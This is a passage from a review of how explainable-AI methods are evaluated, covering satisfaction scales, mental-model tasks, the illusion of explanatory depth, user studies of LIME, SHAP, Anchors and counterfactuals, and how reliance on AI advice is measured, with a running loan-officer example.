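|---|---|
| How do I use it? | Getting the main task done |
| How does it work? | A feeling of satisfaction at understanding the system in general |
| What did it just do? | A feeling of satisfaction at understanding one decision |
| What does it achieve? | Knowing what the system is for |
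| What will it do next? | A feeling of trust, because the system is predictable |
| How much effort will this take? | A feeling of being effective |
| What do I do if it gets it wrong? | Avoiding mistakes |
| How do I avoid the failure modes? | Reducing errors |
| What would it have done if x were different? | Satisfying curiosity about the system |
| Why didn't it do z? | Satisfying curiosity about one decision |

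LIME's list of weights mainly explains what the system just did. However faithful the list is, it gives a loan officer almost no help in deciding what to do when the model is wrong.

Four of the ten goals are feelings. This is probably realistic, since people often stop asking once they feel they understand. But an explanation can then meet the user's goal without being correct.

### From a good explanation to good performance

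Hoffman and colleagues propose that good, satisfying explanations help users improve their rough first mental model of a system, and that a better mental model leads them to trust the system appropriately and perform well with it. Separating these steps is useful because each can fail on its own. A loan officer might like an explanation but learn nothing from it, or understand the system well but have too little time to act on what she knows.

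If the chain holds, researchers could use performance as an easy measure of mental models. Hoffman and colleagues warn against assuming that it does, citing an experiment with a simulated factory process in which people performed well even though their understanding was limited and sometimes wrong. Similarly, an officer at the bank who always follows a model that is right 85% of the time will also be right 85% of the time, even if she understands nothing about it.

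The 2023 version of the paper calls this chain "deficient" as a psychological model but doesn't list the reasons. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), also from Hoffman's group, gives one reason: it is a "spoon feeding" model, in which the system provides an explanation and the user passively absorbs it. In practice, people compare cases, guess at a rule, look for exceptions and explain the system to themselves. A bad explanation can stop this process by giving users too much detail or no way to ask a question, so that they keep whatever flawed model they started with.

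The paper therefore ranks explanations by how much they help people to work a system out for themselves. Its scorecard has seven levels:

1. *Features.* Users see what the system looked at, as in a saliency map or LIME's list of weights.
2. *Successes.* They see cases that the system got right.
3. *Failures.* They see cases that it got wrong.
4. *Reasoning.* They see the rules by which it decides.
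5. *Diagnosis.* They learn why it got certain cases wrong.
6. *Exploration.* They can change the facts of a case and see whether the output changes.
7. *Adaptation.* They can correct the system or its explanations, while improving their own understanding.

Failures are more useful than successes because they can rule out a wrong guess about how the model works. If an officer wrongly believes that the model refuses everyone with a debt, a hundred correct refusals of people with debts will still fit her theory.

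Three researchers used the scorecard on 34 systems from articles about explainable AI and found that many offered only low-level explanations. For example, a fraud-detection tool that used LIME and similar methods to list each feature's contribution scored 1. The first two scorers agreed only about half the time before they discussed their differences and refined the levels' definitions.

A system receives the score of the highest-level element it contains, which can be generous. One system for surgeons got a 6 for its "what-if" tool, although the tool gave them little information about how changing a patient's details affected the prediction. The scorecard therefore measures what developers have given users, and researchers need other methods to find out what users have learned. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) similarly points out that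 interactive explanations give people access to more information but don't guarantee they will understand it.

### Checklists and ratings

The quickest measures are questionnaires. Hoffman and colleagues offer two, which look alike but have different purposes.

The *goodness checklist* is for researchers who did not build the system. They read an explanation and answer yes or no to seven statements about it, such as that it is detailed enough or that it shows how reliable the software is. They judge the explanation on its own, which fits poorly with the view that explanation is an interaction. The checklist is still a sensible way to catch obvious faults before recruiting users.

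The *satisfaction scale* measures explanation satisfaction, the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Users who have worked with the system rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with seven statements, including that they know how the system works, that the explanation seems complete and that it is useful to their goals. *Measures for explainable AI* notes that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is patchy or wrong.

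Neither questionnaire has an item on whether the explanation is true, so a false explanation could get full marks on both. Users usually couldn't answer such an item anyway.

Hoffman and colleagues tested the satisfaction scale at a meeting of researchers in the DARPA programme, where 35 people judged whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They converted these judgements into a score from −1 to +1, where anything above 0 means that more than half of the raters thought an item essential or useful. The average scores for different groups of raters ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, and the paper cites 0.50 as a benchmark. Many raters found one item, about irrelevant details, confusing, and the 2023 version of the scale leaves it out.

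The paper also reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, which is high, since the maximum is 1. Alpha measures how closely people's answers to different items correlate, but it doesn't show what the items measure. Seven questions about how pleasant an explanation is to read would probably have a high alpha too.

For the second test, eight volunteers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as how computers predict hurricanes. Experts had written the good ones. The researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements. The mean rating was 42.75 for good explanations and 30.00 for bad ones. (The volunteers must have used a longer or differently scored version of the scale than the one published in 2023, on which the maximum is 35.)

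Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but their evidence is weak because it comes from only eight students and junior researchers at their own institute. The bad explanations also had several flaws at once, so the volunteers may have rated them poorly just for being short. A more relevant test for explainable AI would use an explanation that is clear, detailed and false. The findings of Shymanski and colleagues suggest that such an explanation might well get a high score.

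### Tasks that bring out a mental model

Asking people to demonstrate their understanding of a system is different from asking whether they understand it. Hoffman and colleagues list eleven kinds of task researchers have used to draw out mental models, most of them from older work on teaching and machine design. In four of the main ones, people give their own account of a system or criticize someone else's.

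In *teach-back*, also called self-explanation, people explain in their own words how the system works. The loan officer might explain the bank's model to a new colleague. This can produce rich information, and explaining also helps people learn. But transcripts take a long time to analyse, and some people can't easily put what they know into words. Researchers can prompt them, for example by asking when the system might give a wrong answer.

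*Diagramming* avoids some of the problems with verbal descriptions. People draw the parts of a system and label the connections between them, so a researcher can quickly see that an officer has linked "debt" to "refuse" and left out the house move. A diagram can be thorough, and researchers can compare it with an expert's, but it takes time to make.

In *glitch detection*, researchers plant mistakes in an explanation and ask people to find them. An officer who accepts the planted sentence "a recent house move has no effect" shows a gap in her mental model. The task can also make people notice their own misconceptions, though knowledge shields may prevent this. Researchers also have to invent suitable mistakes.

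In the short version of the *ShadowBox* task, people read an explanation, list what is right and wrong with it, and then compare their list with an expert's. It is quick for everyone, and researchers don't have to work through long transcripts. But people comment only on the explanation they are given, so much of their mental model may never come up.

### Scoring an account of cruise control

These tasks mostly produce sentences, and researchers need a way to turn sentences into scores. Hoffman and colleagues show how with an expert's account of a car's cruise control. They break it down into ten concepts (such as the car's speed), seven relations between concepts (such as "mounted on") and six propositions, each of which states how some of the concepts are related. They print only a few of these items, but the six propositions are presumably close to the following:

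- The drive shaft has a magnet mounted on it.
- The control unit detects the drive shaft's rotation.
- The control unit calculates the car's speed.
- The control unit controls an electric motor.
- The motor connects to the accelerator linkage.
- The cruise control adjusts the engine speed until someone disengages it.

The researcher then calculates what percentage of the expert's concepts, relations and propositions also appear in the user's account. In the paper's example, a user says that the unit has to know the car's speed and control the throttle or accelerator. The user doubts that the unit detects the engine speed.

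Hoffman and colleagues don't score these comments, but it's easy to do. The user mentions about five of the ten concepts (the control unit, the cruise control, the car's speed, the accelerator and the engine speed), or 50%. Only one of the seven relations, "controls", clearly matches, or 14%. The score for the propositions depends on the marker. A strict marker might accept only the one about the car's speed, which is one in six, or 17%. A generous marker might decide that someone who knows the unit controls the accelerator also understands the fourth and fifth propositions, and give 50%. Such studies therefore need at least two markers who work independently.

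The percentage suggests how complete a mental model is, but it can be high even when the model contains errors. A user who stated all six propositions and added six false ones would still score 100%. To account for these, the researcher would also have to calculate what share of the user's statements are true. In the example, the user's doubt about whether the system detects engine speed doesn't count either way, because the expert said that the system adjusts engine speed, not that it detects engine speed.

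A more complete mental model isn't necessarily more useful, either. A driver using basic cruise control most needs to know that it won't brake for a queue of traffic ahead. The expert's account doesn't mention this, so a driver would get credit for knowing about the magnet but not for knowing about this limit.

The method also assumes that somebody can write the expert's account. An engineer can write one for a cruise control system, but nobody can fully explain how a large neural network gets from inputs to outputs, so there may be no expert account to score the user's against.

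### Using the model as the answer key

A *prediction task*, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, avoids this problem because the right answers are the model's own outputs. The task is quick. Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it.

The reasons matter because people can predict correctly from a false belief. In the loan example, with a cut-off of 0.5, the bank's model refuses only applicants who have both an unpaid debt and a recent house move. An officer who thinks a debt alone is enough for a refusal will still predict three of the four possible files correctly. If researchers tested her only on the file with both facts and the file with neither, she would get both right. Researchers therefore have to guess beforehand what people are likely to get wrong, and choose cases where those mistakes lead to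 wrong predictions.

Marking predictions only as right or wrong also loses information. In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues asked 69 people to predict the moves of a program that plays an expanded version of noughts and crosses. The program gives every possible move a value, and the researchers scored each prediction by the difference in value between the program's move and the predicted move. If the program rates its own move at 0.60 and the predicted move at 0.58, the person has almost understood the program, but a right-or-wrong score would count the prediction as a miss.

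Participants saw one of two versions of the program's explanations and made 17 predictions each. Marking the predictions right or wrong showed a visible difference between the versions on only one of the 17, while the finer measure showed a difference on six. One version listed the program's five best moves from the previous turn. On three of the six predictions, that list was usually a good guide to the next move. On the other three, the game had just changed direction, and people who had seen the list often picked an outdated move from it.

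Hoffman and colleagues advise researchers to use more than one kind of task, since the results may not agree. In one study they cite, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do. To save time, they suggest giving the slower tasks only to a representative group of 10 to 12 participants. If the participants with better mental models also perform better, later studies can measure performance alone.

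### Why feeling informed is different from being informed

Satisfaction ratings aren't good enough, because people often can't tell how well they understand things. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 and named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

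Researchers have proposed several causes. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who can connect a phone to a wireless speaker may say she knows how it works, even if she knows nothing about radio waves. People may also mistake being able to name a system's parts for understanding how they work together. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, they may believe they know something because they could easily look it up or ask an AI. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, adds that professional scientists may not be so different from everyone else in this respect.

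A list of feature weights seems likely to produce the same illusion, because it shows the parts of a decision but not how they interact. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested this with a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. They ran one moderated study with 40 people and another with 107 crowd workers online. Participants saw tables of 16 loan requests, with colours showing how much each fact raised or lowered the predicted risk according to SHAP. They could also load new requests, or invent one and see the prediction. They then wrote down how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

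| Stage after which participants rated themselves | Mean, supervised (40) | Mean, online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | Not included | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel better informed. But they answered only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly on average, compared with 2.85 for the supervised group and about 1.9 expected from guessing. After seeing their results, the online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

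Writing an explanation, the usual way to reduce the illusion, worked only in the supervised study. Participants in that study spent nearly ten minutes exploring the explanations, while the online participants spent under four. The online participants also made less accurate predictions but were more confident in them.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, which showed where their mental models were wrong. They noticed that facts interacted but misjudged how much. Some assumed that a fact would always push the risk steadily in one direction, and called the AI illogical when it didn't. Participants could try out invented applicants, which would probably put this tool at Level 6 of the scorecard, so even fairly rich explanations can leave people overconfident.

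Nobody answered the questions before seeing the explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations taught people. Participants had also just heard that they got most of a test wrong, which would partly explain the last fall in their ratings. But the experiment does show that their earlier ratings were a poor guide to how well they would do.

Explanations that seem easy may also be the most likely to mislead people. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants found an explanation easiest when they understood the information it stated but had a poor grasp of what it left unspecified. People can also underestimate their understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites one in which showing people a model's inner workings improved their understanding but had no significant effect on how well they thought they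 understood.

Researchers still rely on self-ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) recruited 128 people in August 2026 and showed them seven graphics that explain AI predictions, including LIME and SHAP charts. Everyone saw each graphic once by itself and once with a text about it written by a language model. On five-point scales, the text raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. People who had rarely used explanation tools gained the most. An earlier run with 63 other people and an older language model gave similar results.

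Truss and colleagues measured each outcome with a single statement, such as "I understand how the model works", and did not test comprehension. They acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand, or may have created an illusion of understanding by sounding logical, but their data can't show which happened.

The graphic with the largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points, was a heat map of a faulty circuit board. The accompanying text stated that the map shows where the model found something unusual, not why. Participants may well have learned to read the map, which would be useful, but that falls short of knowing how the model works. The text also mentioned that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. That is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the system reached its answer.

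## Whether explanations help people predict a model

The most direct test of people's mental models is to ask them to predict a model's outputs for new cases or edited versions of old ones. This test can overstate or understate their understanding. The bank's model agrees with loan officers about 85% of the time, so an officer who ignored it and decided each file as she always has would predict its output correctly about that often without learning anything about it. An engineer with a printout of every weight knows exactly how the model works but couldn't calculate a single output in her head. A good experiment therefore needs cases where the model does something unexpected and a comparison group that sees no explanations, but few experiments have both.

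### The whole truth about a music recommender

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, an early experiment on how much an explanation should contain, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished soundness from completeness. Soundness, which is close to fidelity, is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system. Completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers.

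Researchers built a music recommender that searched the records of about 200,000 listeners for the 15 whose tastes were most like the user's. It then chose songs by combining the votes of 100 decision trees, which used features such as tempo and energy. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs and read explanations on paper. The soundest explanations showed some of the real trees. Less sound explanations showed a single tree that imitated the 100, and the least sound explanations showed a rule with only one feature. The most complete explanations added the system's confidence in each song and a flow chart of the whole process.

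People who got the soundest and most complete explanations took three of the top four scores for their mental models, while most of those who got a middling version scored near the bottom. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the middling version to work best. They concluded that completeness matters more than soundness. But another group saw the same flow chart with the one-feature rule, and nobody in it correctly described how the system chose songs. Only people whose explanations were both sound and complete did.

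With about four people per group, the experiment was too small to show which quality matters more. Participants were also scored on their correct statements minus their incorrect ones, and people who have read more facts have more to repeat. *Tell me more?*, an earlier study by the same researchers, is better evidence that such knowledge is useful. The participants whose mental models improved most were also better at getting the recommender to do what they wanted, although they had learned about it from a human instructor.

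### Rules with a stated scope

LIME's formula for the loan applicant doesn't show which other customers it fits, so a loan officer could easily apply it to someone for whom it is wrong. In 2018 Ribeiro and colleagues published Anchors, a method that produces if-then rules instead. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model very probably gives the same output, whatever the other facts are. The software finds these conditions by running the model on altered copies of the case, as LIME does.

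With the bank's cut-off at 0.5, the rule "if there is a debt, the model refuses" is wrong for customers who haven't recently moved house. If half of the customers with a debt have moved, the rule is right half the time, which is far too rarely for an anchor. Adding the move as a second condition makes the rule right every time, so the anchor is "if there is a debt and a recent house move, the model refuses".

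The officer now knows exactly which files the rule covers, but the rule doesn't help her predict the decision on any others. If the applicant cleared her debt, the rule would no longer apply to her, and she still might not get the loan.

This makes it hard to test anchors fairly. If people can skip cases they are unsure about, a very narrow rule will look excellent, because they will answer only the few cases it covers. If they have to answer every case, they will have to guess on most of them.

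### Five kinds of explanation compared

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required people to answer every case. They also fixed a more serious problem in three earlier studies, which had people predict the model's output for the same cases that the explanations described. An explanation can reveal that output. LIME's explanations, for example, include the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal used separate cases for the forward test, and balanced the ones the model got right against the ones it got wrong, so that knowing the true answer didn't help.

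The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for an edited version of a case, before and after seeing an explanation of its output for the original.

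Besides LIME and Anchors, the researchers tested a "decision boundary" method, which lists edits that would flip the output, and a "prototype" method, which shows the most similar known example. They also tested a composite of all four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. The last two columns regroup the same answers by type of test.

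| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| *Accuracy beforehand* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME's on income records and the prototype method's on the counterfactual test. Even these are weak evidence, because about one of 20 comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if none of the explanations had any effect. LIME's true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. The prototype method is itself a neural network, so its result partly reflects how predictable that network is.

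No group took the test twice without explanations, so practice could account for some of the gains. It probably didn't account for much, since most of the changes are close to zero.

The composite is evidence that more complete explanations aren't always better. Students gave it some of the highest quality ratings, but it raised their accuracy on income records by only 0.3 points. In general, their ratings didn't predict which explanations would help them in the counterfactual test.

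### Reasoning with weights and with rules

Studies like this one show whether an explanation helped but not how people used it. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tried to find out. They trained one neural network to grade wines and another to separate edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, using six facts about each item. They imitated each network with a linear formula ("weights") and with a small decision tree ("rules"). Participants saw the outputs only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so knowing about wine gave them little advantage.

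First, 24 students thought aloud while using the explanations. When shown weights, some roughly multiplied each fact by its weight and added up the results. Others ignored the numbers and noted which facts counted for or against each type. When shown a tree, they followed the branches. To change an output, some worked backwards from the formula, and others raised or lowered a fact's value to cross one of the tree's thresholds. Some repeated what they had done in an earlier case.

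The researchers built these strategies into CoXAM, a computer simulation of a user who forgets things and doesn't want to spend too long on each case. It learns to favour the strategy with the highest value of

*V* = *U* − γ*T*

where *U* is the chance of being right, *T* is the expected time and γ is how much the user minds spending it. For rough arithmetic, the simulation measures how clear the evidence is with

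*e* = |Σ *wᵢxᵢ*| / Σ |*wᵢxᵢ*|

where *wᵢ* is the weight of fact *i* and *xᵢ* is its value. If two facts contribute +6 and +5, then *e* is 11/11, or 1, and the answer is obvious. If they contribute +6 and −5, *e* is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the simulated user becomes slower and more likely to make a mistake. A real student described the same trouble with totals close to zero.

In the main experiment, 340 people recruited online saw weights, rules or a random mixture. Each predicted the network's output for 40 cases and then tried to change that output in 40 more. They could see the explanation in some trials but not in others.

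When people who had learned the rules couldn't see them, their accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. So for wine, people working from memory did better with weights (72.3%) than with rules. For mushrooms, people who could see the explanation did better with rules (78.7%) than with weights (65.6%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues think this is because the patterns in the mushroom data were less linear, which suits a tree better than a formula. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller, which may have helped.

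Flipping the output was harder. For wine, people succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules, and for mushrooms the difference was not significant. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because guessing gives a 50% chance of predicting an output but not of flipping it.

Some of the failures may not have been the users' fault. Users were told to change one fact as little as possible, so a careful user would aim just past the point where the formula or tree changed its answer. The network's answer often changed at a different point, and in the simulation, users who overshot did better. A loan applicant who understood her explanation perfectly could fail in the same way if she paid off exactly as much debt as it implied she needed to.

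Every group in the experiment saw an explanation at some point, so the experiment compares weights with rules but doesn't show how much either adds to practice with feedback. CoXAM closely reproduced the average forward accuracy in each condition, with a correlation of 0.91. But the researchers had fitted it to the same people's answers, so this is weaker evidence than correctly predicting new people's answers.

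### When the explanation contains the answer

A second experiment by the same team did include a group without explanations. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, tested 335 people on models that used five facts to predict income, forest type or wine quality. Some people saw "attributions", which are LIME or SHAP charts with bars pointing towards one label or the other. Others saw "importance", which keeps only the bars that support the model's prediction, so no bar points towards a particular label. After ten practice cases with feedback, people predicted the model's output for 18 cases with the explanation and 18 without it, then repeated the whole session.

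| Explanation | Income | Forest type | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None at any stage | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| Importance, on screen | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Attributions, on screen | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Importance, now hidden | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| Attributions, now hidden | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |

The 94.7% accuracy for forest type mostly reflects people's ability to compare the lengths of bars. Anyone who sees which side has more bar can usually read off the answer without knowing anything about the model. When people no longer had the charts, their accuracy fell to 56.6%, slightly below that of people who had never seen an explanation. Hase and Bansal had tried to prevent people from reading the answer off the explanation in this way.

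Bin Rawshan and colleagues write that people who had trained with explanations kept an advantage after losing them. Their significance tests support this in only one of six comparisons, the one for importance explanations on the wine data. The income results lean in the same direction, and the experiment could have missed a real effect because only about one participant in seven was in the group without explanations. The forest-type results show no sign of an effect.

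CoAX itself is a simulation of how people use these charts. In its simplest form, the simulated user compares a new case with remembered ones and favours the label of those most like it. With the researchers' setting for forgetting, a remembered case counts for

*S* = *e*^(−α*d*) / √*t*

where *d* is how different it is from the new case, *t* is how long ago the user saw it, and α sets how much differences matter. A case that the user saw four times as long ago counts half as much. Other versions add up the bars, or compare only the facts with the longest bars.

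The researchers checked which version best fitted each person's answers and inferred from that how the person had reasoned. When people saw attributions, all of them seemed to add up the bars, except those whose answers were best explained as guessing. When they saw importance scores, they used a mixture of strategies, and in 22% to 35% of sessions they seemed to ignore the explanation. A few apparently treated the scores as facts about the case. Leaving out the direction of each bar therefore made people less consistent in how they reasoned, as well as less accurate.

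These strategies are inferred from patterns of right and wrong answers, and other accounts might also fit them. For people given attributions, a small neural network fitted the answers better than CoAX did on a measure that penalises models with more adjustable settings.

### Ranges instead of single values

Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have produced a different output. For a house-price model, a point counterfactual might be "with a living area of 95 square metres, the predicted price would have been €50,000 lower". An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 90 to 100 square metres, and may give ranges for several facts about the house at once. The range is intended to help people understand more about how the model behaves in general.

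*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) assigned 236 online participants to one of four groups, which received point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, SHAP scores or no explanation. In the first 20 trials, participants saw ten facts about a Dutch house, the AI's predicted price and any explanation their group received, then estimated the true price. Only the group with interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than the group with no explanation.

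The results don't support the researchers' claim that intervals are clearly superior, because the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another. On the study's standardised scale, intervals reduced the error by 0.164, which was statistically significant, and point counterfactuals reduced it by 0.123, which narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.079).

It is also doubtful that the task measured understanding of the model. People saw the AI's prediction while estimating the true price, so they could have reduced their errors just by staying closer to it. In the next 20 trials, they saw neither the prediction nor the explanation and had to estimate what the AI would predict. This was a proper test of simulatability, and there was no significant difference between any of the groups.

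In a final round, people chose between the AI's estimate and their own. Those who had seen intervals chose the AI's estimate more often than the control group did, as long as all ten facts were visible. So intervals seem to have made people more willing to follow the model without making them better at predicting it.

### Predicting complicated algorithms without explanations

People can sometimes predict a very complicated model with no explanation at all. If a language model has the job of picking out posts about food, most people can guess what it will pick, although nobody could follow its calculations. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, propose that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it has three properties:

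- It is *available*, meaning that the idea behind it comes readily to mind. Ranking posts by likes is available, while ranking them by the proportion of commas is not.
- It is *compact*, meaning that people can hold its behaviour in mind as a single idea. "Engagement" is compact even though it covers likes, views and replies. Likes minus toxicity plus recency is not.
- It is *aligned*, meaning that the algorithm and the person apply the idea in the same way. An algorithm that ranks jokes by funniness will be hard to predict for someone with a different sense of humour.

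They tested this on 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts. Each participant saw a feed that one algorithm had ranked, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. Accuracy averaged 85% for the five algorithms with all three properties and 54% for the rest, where guessing would give 50%. The lowest accuracy in the first group was 79.6%, and the highest in the second was 61.6%. Computational complexity mattered much less. People could predict a language model's ratings of writing quality, but not a simple count of first-person pronouns.

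This is the largest of these experiments and the difference is striking, but "if and only if" is too strong. The researchers themselves decided which algorithms had which properties, and they made several of them unaligned by adding random noise, which would make any algorithm harder to predict. Alignment is also nearly the same as predictability, since it means that the person and the algorithm reach the same answers. The more informative result is that availability and compactness matter even when an algorithm is perfectly regular.

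Popowski and colleagues also asked people how they thought their algorithm worked. Those who described it exactly right predicted 97.5% of its choices. But 8% of all participants scored at least 80% with a description that matched the algorithm barely or not at all. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns were nearly perfect because they ranked posts 15 to 17 days old lower. That rule happened to work for the posts in the study but would probably fail on new ones.

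The participants saw no explanations, so the experiment doesn't show what explanations can do. The theory suggests they might help most when people could easily apply a rule but wouldn't think of it themselves. For example, one sentence mentioning commas might be enough to make the comma algorithm predictable. The house move in the bank's model is probably similar, because a loan officer wouldn't think of it herself. An explanation helps much less if the model combines dozens of unrelated facts, since naming them all doesn't turn them into one idea.

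### Which explanations help, and whom they help

Explanations help most when they use bars to show how strongly each feature pushed the model toward or away from an outcome in the same case people are predicting. These gains have little practical value, because a loan officer who has an explanation of a decision normally has the decision too. She needs to predict the model's decision on the next file, or how its decision on this one would change if the details changed. The evidence that explanations help with these tasks is much weaker. LIME helped students predict a model's output for income records but not for film reviews, and SHAP charts did not help people predict a model's classifications of forest types.

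When people predict what a model will do in new cases, the form of the explanation seems to matter less than how well it suits the model and the task. A short decision tree works well when people can keep it on screen and the model behaves roughly like a tree. Linear weights are easier to remember and suit models in which each fact pushes the output steadily in one direction. This may be why earlier comparisons conflict. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite a large study in which people found decision trees easier to interpret than a linear model, and another, on editing text, in which linear weights helped. The evidence on point counterfactuals is also mixed. Röber and colleagues list several studies in which these explanations improved people's performance and others in which they didn't, although people usually say they find them useful.

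Choosing explanations according to what a person gets wrong might also help. In *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*, Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020) tried this with a network that told two Japanese characters apart. Their program identified the kind of case a participant predicted worst, such as the network's false alarms, and showed an explanation for that kind. Participants did somewhat better than with randomly chosen explanations when the program could show typical examples, but not when it showed only saliency maps. The results varied so much between people that the advantage may be due to chance.

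Nearly all these results come from students and online workers who dealt with a handful of facts for less than an hour. Experts might do better, since someone who knows the field can treat as one idea what a novice sees as several unrelated ones. Members of the public might do worse than the participants, some of whom were screened. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded everyone who failed a simple check on reading the screen and the explanations. This removed 165 of 500 people from the CoAX experiment and 300 of 640 from the one on weights and rules. A bank can't exclude customers who would fail such a check, so the published accuracy figures probably overstate how well its customers would do.

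## Whether understanding leads to better reliance

Suppose an explanation has helped the loan officer predict the bank's model quite well. The fourth of the five claims is that she will use the model better as a result, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. To do that, she has to notice when the model's output is a mistake, not just predict what it will be.

### Trust and reliance

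Trust is an attitude, in this case the officer's belief that the model's advice is good, and reliance is the behaviour of following that advice. An officer with forty files to clear by lunchtime may rely on a model she distrusts. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, as in the husky and wolf study, where nobody had to act on the classifier's answers. To measure reliance, they have to record what people decide.

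*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) sorts reliance by whether the AI's advice was right and whether the person followed it.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The person doesn't follow it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

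If there are more than two options, rejecting wrong advice isn't enough, because the person may replace it with another wrong answer.

The table classifies reliance by its outcome, which can be unfair. An officer who follows an adviser that has been right 95% of the time will sometimes follow a wrong recommendation, and the table counts that as over-reliance even if nobody could have foreseen the mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes this outcome-graded reliance from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following the advice was a sensible policy.

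An explanation that merely makes people more trusting will lead them to follow more of both the right and the wrong advice. Suppose the model's advice is right on 85 of 100 files, and an officer follows 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. She decides 68 + 7.5 = 75.5 files correctly. If an explanation raises the two percentages to 90% and 80%, her total rises to 76.5 + 3 = 79.5, although she catches only 3 of the 15 mistakes instead of 7 or 8. If the advice had been right on only 60 files, the same change would have lowered her total from 68 to 62. So in an experiment with a very accurate AI, an explanation can look useful even if it only makes people more compliant.

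### The apartment-price experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four online experiments with 3,800 people, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants used a model to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, for typical apartments, the same predicted price. Only the version of the model they were shown differed. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and was either clear, with its formula on screen, or a black box.

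The clear two-feature model was about as readable as a model can be:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group had no model. The second experiment repeated this with 750 people and divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants.

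The paper mostly reports test statistics, but these imply approximate effect sizes, given here in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear two-feature model against the other three: how much better people predicted the model's output | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Clear two-feature model against eight-feature black box: difference in how closely people followed typical predictions | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) |
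| Clear models against black boxes: how much closer people stayed to one badly inflated prediction | 0.19 | 0.34 |

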